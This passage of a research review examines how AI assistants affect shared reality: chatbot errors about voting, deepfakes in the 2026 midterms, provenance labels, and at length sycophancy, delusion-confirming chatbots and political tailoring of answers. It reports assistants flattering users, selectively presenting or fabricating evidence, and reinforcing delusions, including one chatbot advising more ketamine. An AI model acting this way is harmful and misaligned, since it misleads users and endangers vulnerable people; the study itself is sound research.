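Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed the method. McQue (2026) reported on the research for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the exchange that followed. Anthropic said that part of the testing used its API, through which other companies' software queries the model, and that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar. Outsiders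 cannot yet say who is right because that comparison was internal, so the figure of one in three for Claude is less certain than the average for all seven. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. OpenAI complained that the questions in a separate test, in which NPR's reporters pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, were designed to elicit a particular response.

Schaul and Duncan found more errors in a harder test for The Washington Post. They asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every county in the United States and analysed more than 3,000 results. The chatbots failed to identify an address's congressional district 48% of the time. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The mistakes often came from websites that the chatbots cited, so a reader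 who followed the link to check would have found the same mistake there. These websites appeared to be partly AI-generated.

If the 12% of adults in the AP-NORC poll had each asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers were seriously misleading, about 0.7% of adults would have received a seriously misleading answer. That is well over a million people. They lived in different places, but the same number in one place could matter in a close race if they believed what they read. Errors about deadlines are also scattered and unrelated to party, so they harm shared reality less than their number suggests, and people learn of most of them on polling day.

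### The reply that accuracy is rising and users already discount

Defenders of assistants can point to improvement. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of news answers when it first tested them in late 2024, and in 37% in its part of the EBU study about half a year later. Assistants already do well on some politically charged subjects. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 on falsehoods such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the chatbots consistently pushed back.

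If many people also distrust AI, the problem may be too little trust in it, rather than too much, as is usually feared. Someone who believes only half the answers of an assistant that is right 95% of the time rejects many true ones. The loss is largest for people whose other sources are worse, such as someone who would otherwise learn about vaccines from a stranger's video.

This reply is right about averages, but it does not show that people's trust matches the reliability of each answer. Assistants do best on subjects that many websites cover accurately and struggle with local, recent or obscure ones, but the prose looks the same in both cases. A user could hardly guess that the product on her phone makes three times as many mistakes about registration deadlines as the one on her colleague's. So distrusting AI in general does little to protect her from a specific wrong answer, and it leads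 her to reject some right ones. If chatbots become a default source of facts, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan forecasts, the remaining errors will also reach many more people.

### True evidence dismissed as fake

Shared reality can also fail when people trust too little. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called one version of this the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019). As people learn how convincing forgeries have become, a politician caught out by a genuine recording gains the defence of calling it fake.

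In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can gain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Across five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, some participants read about real scandals and others watched video of them. Some then read such a dismissal from the politician involved. It raised support for the politician more effectively than an apology or silence when the evidence was a written report, but had no reliable effect when the evidence was video.

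That second result was reassuring at the time, but the data come from 2020 to 2022, when few people had seen a machine-made video that could pass for real. Many have now, so it would be useful for a new experiment to test whether the tactic still fails against video.

Fakes may also create doubt directly. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain a manipulated video of Barack Obama. More of them were uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones had less trust in news on social media. Warnings about misinformation can do similar harm. In *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (2024), Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks and media literacy lessons on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants believed false claims less afterwards, but also believed true ones less.

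None of this amounts to full general doubt. The best evidence is *Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), which combined 67 articles with about 194,000 participants in 40 countries. People rated true headlines as more accurate than false ones by 1.12 standard deviations, a very large difference for this field. They also leaned towards suspicion, making more mistakes by doubting true headlines than by believing false ones. However, most of the experiments used short written headlines and took place before convincing fake video was common.

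Experts are more worried than these results warrant. For *The Verification Crisis* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl questioned 21 specialists, most of them European, in the second half of 2025. On a scale from 1 to 7, the specialists rated the threat from fake video at 6.4 on average, machine-written text at 6.1, cloned voices at 5.9 and fake images at 5.8. One policy adviser was less worried that people would believe a particular lie than that they would "stop believing in the possibility of truth altogether". Several thought text was the deeper danger, because somebody can debunk a single fake video, whereas thousands of machine-written comments can create a false impression of public opinion. That would damage common knowledge in particular, since people would misjudge what others believe even if their own beliefs were sound.

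The survey had 21 respondents, some of whom the researchers found through other respondents, so it records what a circle of concerned people think. It doesn't show how common the view is among experts, or whether it is correct. One answer soon faced a rough test. Nineteen of the 21 placed election interference by fake video among the three most urgent risks, and within a year the United States held an election in which such interference was widespread.

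### Deepfakes in the 2026 midterms

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that American campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much on these advertisements as in the 2024 cycle, and that 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The multiple is so large mostly because campaigns spent no more than about $62,000 in the 2024 cycle. Many AI-made advertisements aren't deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos in which AI makes real people appear to do or say things they did not. Campaigns can also use the same tools to draw a cartoon or a crowd scene.

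There had been many warnings. A month before the vote, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) noted that experts had also predicted a flood of deepfakes for the 2024 presidential election, and argued that there was reason to worry again.

The Harvard Ash Center's field report on the midterms found no standout case of a deepfake that misled voters. Javaid (2026) reached a similar conclusion for NPR in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, won despite being among the most deepfaked candidates in the country.

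His victory is weak evidence by itself. Republicans lost heavily up and down the ballot that year, and the fakes could have reduced his margin without defeating him. One spectacular hoax is also easier to notice than many small ones in private group chats. Still, people had forecast a spectacular hoax, the tools were cheap and capable, plenty of people had a motive, and no such hoax emerged. This should lower estimates of how easily a fake video can fool an electorate when opponents, reporters and election officials are all watching for one.

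The outcome is weaker evidence against the worry that people will doubt genuine evidence, because a voter who dismisses a real recording leaves no hoax for researchers to find. To measure this doubt, researchers would have to show voters real footage from the campaign, record what share called it fake, and compare that share with earlier elections.

### What provenance labels can and cannot repair

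The specialists whom Loth and colleagues questioned had little confidence in software that detects fakes, rating its effectiveness at about 3.4 out of 7 on average. Ahmed reported that most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material. A person who asks an assistant whether a clip is real may therefore get a confident answer that is little better than a guess.

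The specialists preferred provenance, which means recording where a file came from instead of trying to work it out later. The main standard, C2PA, is maintained by a coalition of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that follows it computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, adds a record of how the file was made, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone has altered even a single pixel without recording the change, the fingerprint no longer matches the file.

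This helps photographers and broadcasters because it makes a true recording harder to dismiss. If a politician calls a damaging video fake, a newspaper can respond by showing an unbroken chain of signatures from the camera to its website, without relying on anyone's ability to spot a forgery. Provenance therefore does more to stop people from dismissing real evidence as fake (the liar's dividend) than to stop lies.

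Labeling files with their origin does much less to help people judge files that lack a label. Most genuine pictures have none, and taking a screenshot or uploading a picture to a social platform often removes an existing one. A missing label therefore proves nothing, at least until nearly every camera adds one. A valid signature also shows only which device or program produced a file, so a photo of a staged scene can carry one too. Text is even harder to label, because any attached record is lost when somebody retypes it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, some of which published them. A genuine signature from the outlet would only have made those stories look more credible.

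Labels that disclose AI involvement can also add to general doubt. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones, apparently because readers took it to mean that a machine had written the whole article without supervision. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false", but more news will carry the AI label as more newsrooms use AI for routine work.

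Provenance also depends on the second layer of shared reality, agreement on sources, because somebody has to decide whose signatures count. A viewer who thinks the camera makers, broadcasters and standards body are colluding will see a valid signature as another reason for suspicion. People who still accept a common authority can use a label to settle within seconds whether a recording is authentic, which is enough to resolve many ordinary disputes.

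## Assistants that agree with their users

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It leads to mistakes that lean towards the user's own opinion, unlike the wrong registration deadlines that chatbots gave voters in 2026, which were unrelated to what those voters already believed. Two people who disagree can both leave the same assistant feeling that it confirmed their view. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and that such flattery made people less willing to repair their quarrels.

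### How training on approval produces agreement

Training on human feedback has two steps. Developers first fit a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers human raters will prefer. They then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters lean even slightly towards answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model will give points for agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the second step makes this bias worse. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

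In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that before this training a model agrees with a user's mistake in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. In the most common type of reward model, a 60:40 preference means that

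odds of agreeing after training = odds before × 1.5^β

Raising β from 1 to 5 would increase how often the model agrees with the mistake from 39% to 76%, even though the raters' mild preference stayed the same.

This bias doesn't inherently favor any political side. Raters reward answers that match the view in the question, so the same training can teach a model to agree with a user who thinks crime is rising and with another who thinks it is falling. The model can also infer a user's view from the wording of a question or from any information it has about her politics. The effect should be small on facts the model already states reliably, because it then writes few answers that agree with a mistaken user, and training has little to reinforce. The effect can be larger on obscure or disputed facts.

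Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on general-knowledge questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less common on the others.

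Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. The paper conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as when an app's users press a thumbs-up button.

### What an affirmation is worth

Suppose a user who is 50% sure of a claim puts it to an assistant, and the assistant affirms it. How much surer she should become depends on how often the assistant affirms true claims and how often it affirms false ones:

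odds after = odds before × (chance of affirming if true ÷ chance of affirming if false)

Suppose a user thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and believes that the assistant affirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Each affirmation then multiplies her odds by 9, so two take her from 1:1 to 81:1, or 98.8% confidence. But if the assistant affirms 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, each affirmation should multiply her odds by only 1.125, and two justify about 56% confidence. Even 56% may be too high, because the calculation treats the two answers as independent, and the second may simply repeat the first.

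Now suppose that her neighbour, who also starts out 50% sure, puts the opposite claim to the same assistant. Only one of the claims is true, so the chance that the assistant affirms both of them twice is 52% (0.9² × 0.8²). Each neighbour would then be 98.8% sure that their own claim is true and the other's is false. If the assistant were as reliable as they think it is, the chance of it affirming both claims twice would be less than 1% (0.9² × 0.1²).

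Neighbours who knew the true rates would avoid the clash, but they would learn almost nothing from the assistant, so each would stay close to 50%. Sycophancy can therefore give false confidence to people who don't notice it and make the assistant nearly useless to people who do.

### The MIT model of delusional spiralling

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, extended this kind of reasoning to long conversations. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she changes her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She starts out giving each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, a 50% chance of being right, then talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds.

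In each round she voices an opinion at random, with odds that match her belief, so if she is 70% sure of "yes" she says it 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one reports whatever piece of evidence best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always. The user assumes that it is always impartial.

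Each report multiplies her odds for the answer it supports by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). Once she has heard 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one, she is more than 99% sure that the false answer is right, which the paper calls a catastrophic spiral. An early run of misleading reports makes her more likely to voice the false answer, and the chatbot then gives her more support for it.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in just 10% of rounds, and they happened in half of all conversations when it was sycophantic in every round. The users all started with the same belief in the same world, yet some ended up nearly certain of the truth and others nearly certain of its opposite. In another set of runs,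 the chatbot made up evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion. This also misled some users, but fewer, so the chatbot's agreement with users added to the harm done by fabrication.

The researchers then tested two remedies. One was to make the chatbot report only true evidence but let it choose which evidence to report. Spirals became less common but didn't stop, because some true evidence often supports a false opinion. When the chatbot has two pieces of evidence to choose from, at least one supports the false opinion in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²), whereas an impartial chatbot would report such evidence in only 40%.

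The other remedy was to warn the user. She started out unsure how sycophantic the chatbot was and inferred it from how often it agreed with her. Spirals became much rarer, but when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds, they were still more common than with an impartial one. Above 50%, it agreed so constantly that she noticed and stopped believing it. Combining the remedies did not eliminate spirals. A warned user was worse off with a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than with one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

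United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes this paper as a "formal mathematical proof", but its results come from simulations whose settings the researchers chose because they seemed plausible. The simulated user also has no other source of information, such as a newspaper or a doctor she could ask about vaccines, and a few independent reports could interrupt a spiral early on. The simulations make it hard to blame spirals entirely on stupidity or carelessness, but they don't show how many real people are in one.

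### Experiments with real users

Rathje and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports the best-known experiments on political opinions, which had 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, some with a version instructed to validate their views, and some with a version instructed to challenge them. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

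People who talked to the validating chatbots developed more extreme opinions and became more certain of them, while the challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased. This is evidence against the idea that users will discount flattery, since they have to notice it first.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots offered one-sided facts, and others simply agreed or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in participants' opinions, and validation for most of their enjoyment. That fits the MIT simulations, in which presenting true facts selectively was enough to mislead users.

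However, these chatbots were sycophantic because the researchers had told them to be. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the ordinary versions had no effect on people's attitudes in Rathje's experiments. The participants also rated their support for policies, so the results are more about how extreme people's opinions were than whether they disagreed about facts. They gave these ratings right after a brief chat.

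In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, and an ordinary chatbot had some effect on their confidence. The 105 participants who had help from an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident between the first round and the third, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The paper attributes the danger of sycophancy to biased selection of examples. The sycophantic chatbots kept offering examples that fitted the user's guess, whereas random examples included numbers that contradicted it.

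Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest test and got the most reassuring result. They asked about 1,500 American adults to make decisions from a set of 30, including how much to save, how much money to share with a stranger and what a company would earn. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes first. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the user's leaning. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

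The explanation may be that a slanted adviser still passes on information. Even the sycophantic chatbot mentioned some facts and counterarguments that participants had missed, and their answers became more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people roughly allow for the flattery they are used to. When they instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, participants' views stopped converging, but did not move further apart than those of people who had decided alone. Weekly users of AI converged more than people who used it less, which also suggests that experience helps.

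Few of these decisions involve a political party or cause. Someone with no settled view on how many tasks to accept at 25 cents each has little to defend, unlike someone who has argued about immigration for 20 years. Based on the experiment, everyday sycophancy is unlikely to push people apart on most subjects, but it could on political facts.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Experiments last minutes, and participants know they are being studied. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at ordinary use instead. The team, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS, had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They used a tool that summarizes conversations so that nobody had to read the originals.

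One category was "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. Severe cases, in which the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100. Distortion most often arose through sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. In one group of conversations, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" as users built stories about being followed and watched.

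Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026. If each had only one conversation a week, and severe cases were as common as with Claude, ChatGPT would have about 109,000 a day.

These numbers are counts of conversations, and nobody knows how many people are behind them. The 76,000 conversations could come from different people each day or largely from the same ones, and the second possibility would matter far less for a whole society. A transcript also can't show what a user would have believed without the assistant, or whether she still held a new belief a week later. The rate of adopted beliefs is probably too low, because people seldom say in a chat that they have changed their minds. But the classifier may have rated some cases as more severe than they were.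 Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a moderate case rated as severe would still count as agreement by that measure. Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own models, although it published its instructions so that others could repeat the work.

The distortion was most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, such as whether a partner was a narcissist, and most of it did not concern public facts. A false belief about a partner can ruin a relationship, but it doesn't affect whether a country agrees on its election results. Conversations about society and culture were still among the riskier ones. About 5% of them had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

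The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Problematic conversations became more common over that year, but the team couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A company that trained a model on such ratings without correcting for this would be rewarding it for problematic conversations.

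### Delusions that develop with a chatbot

Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He came to suspect the chatbot was flattering him, but the delusion kept growing. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300 by the time their paper appeared, and reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

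In several laboratory tests, models confirmed the delusions of simulated users, but as *DelusionEval* (2026) points out, those tests did not use real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed nearly 400,000 messages from the real chat logs of people with delusions, many of whom had come to believe that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. This is good evidence that chatbots helped sustain these delusions, though it can't show whether the same people would have become deluded anyway.

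The philosopher Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that false beliefs of this kind arise in the exchange between person and machine. People usually say that AI hallucinates when it produces a falsehood, which a user may then accept. The University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* contrasts this with Osler's idea that we can also hallucinate *with* AI. Osler draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that some thinking is spread across a person and their tools, as when someone uses a diary to remember appointments. A diary can only preserve a mistaken belief, but an assistant can add reasons and details that the user then builds on. If Osler is right, checking an assistant's answers one by one will miss part of the problem, because each answer may be a reasonable continuation of the last.

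The popular name for these cases, "AI psychosis", is disputed. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve hallucinations, delusions and disorganised thinking, but many published stories describe only delusions. A clinician writing in Future of Good's *Reports of 'AI psychosis' are emerging* says that the term is shorthand, not a formal diagnosis, that most users are not harmed, and that the danger is greatest for people who have a psychotic disorder or are at high risk of one. Hudon and Stip (2025) likewise use the term only as a description, for the ways a chatbot may shape the start or content of a psychotic experience.

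Much of the disagreement is about whether chatbots cause delusions. Delusions have always reflected the surrounding culture, so a person who would once have heard secret messages on the radio may now find them in a chatbot. In that case, AI changes what people are deluded about, but not how many become deluded. But Hudon and Stip note that a chatbot, unlike a radio, replies, mirrors the user's feelings and returns to the same themes.

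A list of cases can't show whether chatbots cause additional cases of psychosis. If 1 in 5,000 adults develops psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 200,000 people among a billion chatbot users, and many of them would have talked to a chatbot about their delusions. To show that chatbots add to that number, researchers would need to find a higher rate of new cases among heavy users than among otherwise similar people who rarely use chatbots.

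Even if chatbots do cause delusions, a few hundred or a few thousand deluded people would not fracture a society, especially as they tend to believe different things. They would matter mainly as a warning that the same process might be making millions of others slightly too confident in what they already thought. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are evidence against this happening in ordinary decisions, but Rathje's show that it can happen in politics when a chatbot is sycophantic enough.

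### Whether developers are reducing it

Developers say they are making their models less sycophantic, and some measurements support this claim. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran an older set of sycophancy tests on recent models and found a sycophancy rate of 0% in 22 of 24 results.

Tests that ask only one question can miss cases where an assistant gives way later in a conversation. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played users who complained, pleaded, cited their experience and pushed back over five messages. Another model judged whether the assistant gave way without good reason. Eight assistants failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra failed 27%. About a third of the failures were serious enough to change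 the substance of the reply. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply.

The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so these rates don't measure how often it occurs in everyday use. They wrote two versions of each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight assistants tested, failed only one version, they kept that one. Still, the results show that the problem had not been solved by September 2026.

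The same test suggests that developers could reduce sycophancy much further. An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini's failures from 64% to 7% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27% to 3%. It also made the assistants colder. Gemini failed to respond properly to feelings users had shared in 42% of the relevant scenarios, up from 5.5%. Instructions asking for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophancy to 25% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-6 Astra, without the coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned those instructions to their test, so they may work less well elsewhere.

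Sycophancy shows little sign of a steady decline across the industry. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy.

Commercial incentives could increase or reduce sycophancy. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports Osler's view that companies will resist cutting sycophancy because they profit from engagement. When OpenAI released the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained, and the company promised to make it "warmer and friendlier". But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat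 less keen to use it again. Users may like roughly the amount of agreement they already get, in which case competition would give companies little reason to increase or remove it.

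## Different answers for different people and political camps

Sycophancy makes an assistant's answer depend on the opinion a user has just expressed. Answers can also depend on what the assistant has stored about the user from earlier conversations, and on which company's assistant the user chose. Whether any of this divides people over facts depends on which parts of the answers vary.

Two people's answers to the same question can differ in tone, emphasis, sources or stated facts, but only a difference in stated facts is factual divergence in itself. Suppose both ask how their country's economy did last year. The replies differ in tone if one is chatty and the other formal, in emphasis if one dwells on rising wages and the other on rising rents, and in sources if one cites a business newspaper and the other a trade union. They differ in stated facts if one says that unemployment rose and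 the other that it fell.

Differences in which facts and sources assistants choose can still fracture shared reality. Someone who hears only about rising rents may wrongly conclude that most people became poorer. Someone whose assistant always cites one side's newspapers may come to distrust other newspapers, which would weaken agreement on sources even if every cited article were accurate.

Differences in meaning are harder to classify. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) imagine a model that explains "equality" differently to different users. It might tell one that equality means the same rules for everyone, and another that it means the same opportunities. Suppose both users then look into whether men and women have become more equal. The first checks whether any laws still treat men and women differently, and the second checks who gets promoted. They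 could reach opposite conclusions while agreeing on every law and statistic, and each might think the other was denying plain facts.

The example is hypothetical, but it shows how people could seem to disagree about facts when they actually disagree about words. The paper also warns that a model could break up a coalition by giving everyone the same precise definition of its slogan. A slogan like "we are the 99%" can unite people with different grievances because it is vague.

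### What an assistant's memory changes

In a small experiment reported in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) opened new ChatGPT accounts and gave the model the opinions of a typical Republican or Democratic voter on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They then started new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT put more emphasis on the economy and local matters for the Republican-sounding user, and on democracy and the wider world for the Democratic-sounding user.

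A user could hardly have predicted what ChatGPT would save to memory. It saved nothing when the researchers repeated one-line opinions up to ten times. After eight messages about abortion, it saved a long note on the user's views, and then saved a one-line opinion on diversity programmes at the first attempt. The study used GPT-4o, an older model, and only two political characters, and chance probably explains some of the differences between answers.

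*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested how models choose sources, using newer models and much tighter control. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 midterms, such as whether fraud was likely to play a role and which party would win the Senate. For each question, a search tool always returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. For each model and question, Hagar varied only the memory, comparing nine short memories with none. Each combination was run ten times, for 3,000 trials.

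| What the memory said about the user | Average effect on the sources cited |
|---|---|
| Likes a particular publisher | That publisher appeared among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| Is a Republican | Sources shifted right, as if one answer in five had swapped a left-leaning source for a right-leaning one |
| Is a Democrat | A small shift left that could be due to chance |
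| Distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about election integrity | A shift right as large as for a Republican, and 6.3 more answers per 100 cited the false article |
| Is a professor, or an estate agent | No significant effect |
| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable effect |

The largest effect, that assistants favor sources a user has said they like, is also the least worrying, because someone who likes a newspaper will often be glad to see it cited, and the newspaper may be right. But users may not know what an assistant remembers about them, so they can't tell whether it put a source first because it was the best one or because they once said they enjoyed it.

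The Republican memory made some lists of sources more balanced. Without a memory, all six models favoured left-leaning publishers. On a scale from −1 (every source leans left) to 1 (every source leans right), GPT-6.1 Sol averaged −0.36 without a memory and −0.12 with the Republican one. A Republican would have seen a more even selection than a user without a memory, but still a different one from a Democrat's.

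The rise in citations of false articles came entirely from Anthropic's models, and mainly from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited them in 54% of its answers with the distrust memory and 24% without it. OpenAI's three models never cited them. Because the distrust memory mentioned both distrust of the media and a theory about the election, the experiment can't show which mattered. Hagar measured only which articles the models cited. An answer can cite an article to rebut it, so a change in citations doesn't mean that the models told different people that different things were true.

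Hagar used a simple research program instead of the companies' own apps, where memories build up over months. Those memories could have larger effects because they contain more clues about the user, or smaller effects because most of the clues are about things like recipes and spreadsheets.

### How six assistants treat users with different politics

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested what assistants say as well as what they cite. Its scripted users differed only in their politics. Each one gradually revealed a view on a subject over seven messages, then asked a plain question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The study ran 7,500 of these conversations across six systems. Two AI models graded the answers. Both were also among the systems tested, but the main results were the same with either grader alone.

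All six systems moved towards the user's taste on a trivial question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. This shows that they can adapt to a user when their developers have no reason to prevent it. Their behaviour on abortion varied widely.

| System | Abortion answers that took no position | Average position on abortion, lowest to highest by user's view (0 = never legal, 10 = always legal) | Average position on climate change for a strong sceptic and a strong believer (10 = scientific consensus) |
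|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 | 10.0 and 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | moderate | 9.8 and 9.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 | 6.8 and 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 | 10.0 and 10.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 | 10.0 and 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | none | 9.5 and 10.0 |

GPT-5.5 nearly always gave an opinion and adjusted it to the user, telling strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offering strong conservatives a compromise. Claude usually declined to give an opinion, but it took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok gave conservatives answers close to their own views and gave liberals roughly centrist answers. It was also the only system whose answers on gun control followed the user's views on abortion, even though the user had not mentioned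 guns before.

Whether abortion should be legal is mainly a question of values, so these differences are not disagreements about fact. Climate change is a better test because the cause of recent warming is a matter of fact. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and believers almost identical answers, in line with the scientific consensus. Another test, on vaccine safety, suggested that the climate results weren't a fluke. All six systems also condemned Nazism to every user, including one who sympathised with it.

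Grok was the exception, scoring 9.6 when the user had revealed nothing but only 6.8 with strong sceptics. In most of its answers to sceptics, it accepted that people cause climate change but played down how serious it is. But in 22% of its answers to one group of sceptics and 31% to the other, it called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Two neighbours could therefore ask Grok the same factual question and get contradictory answers that matched their politics. Grok moved closer to the consensus when users pressed it for a direct answer, but few people do that when an assistant has just agreed with them.

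Gemma gave the scientific consensus in at least 96% of its answers to believers but took no position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. It rarely gave sceptics false information, but it often left their mistaken beliefs uncorrected.

The audit found little divergence on stated facts, except in Grok's case. But it tested famous questions, on which the models had probably been trained on thousands of consistent documents. Sycophancy can be stronger on obscure or disputed facts, so answers about a local crime figure or last week's jobs report might vary more with the user's politics. Nobody seems to have run an equally careful audit of facts like these.

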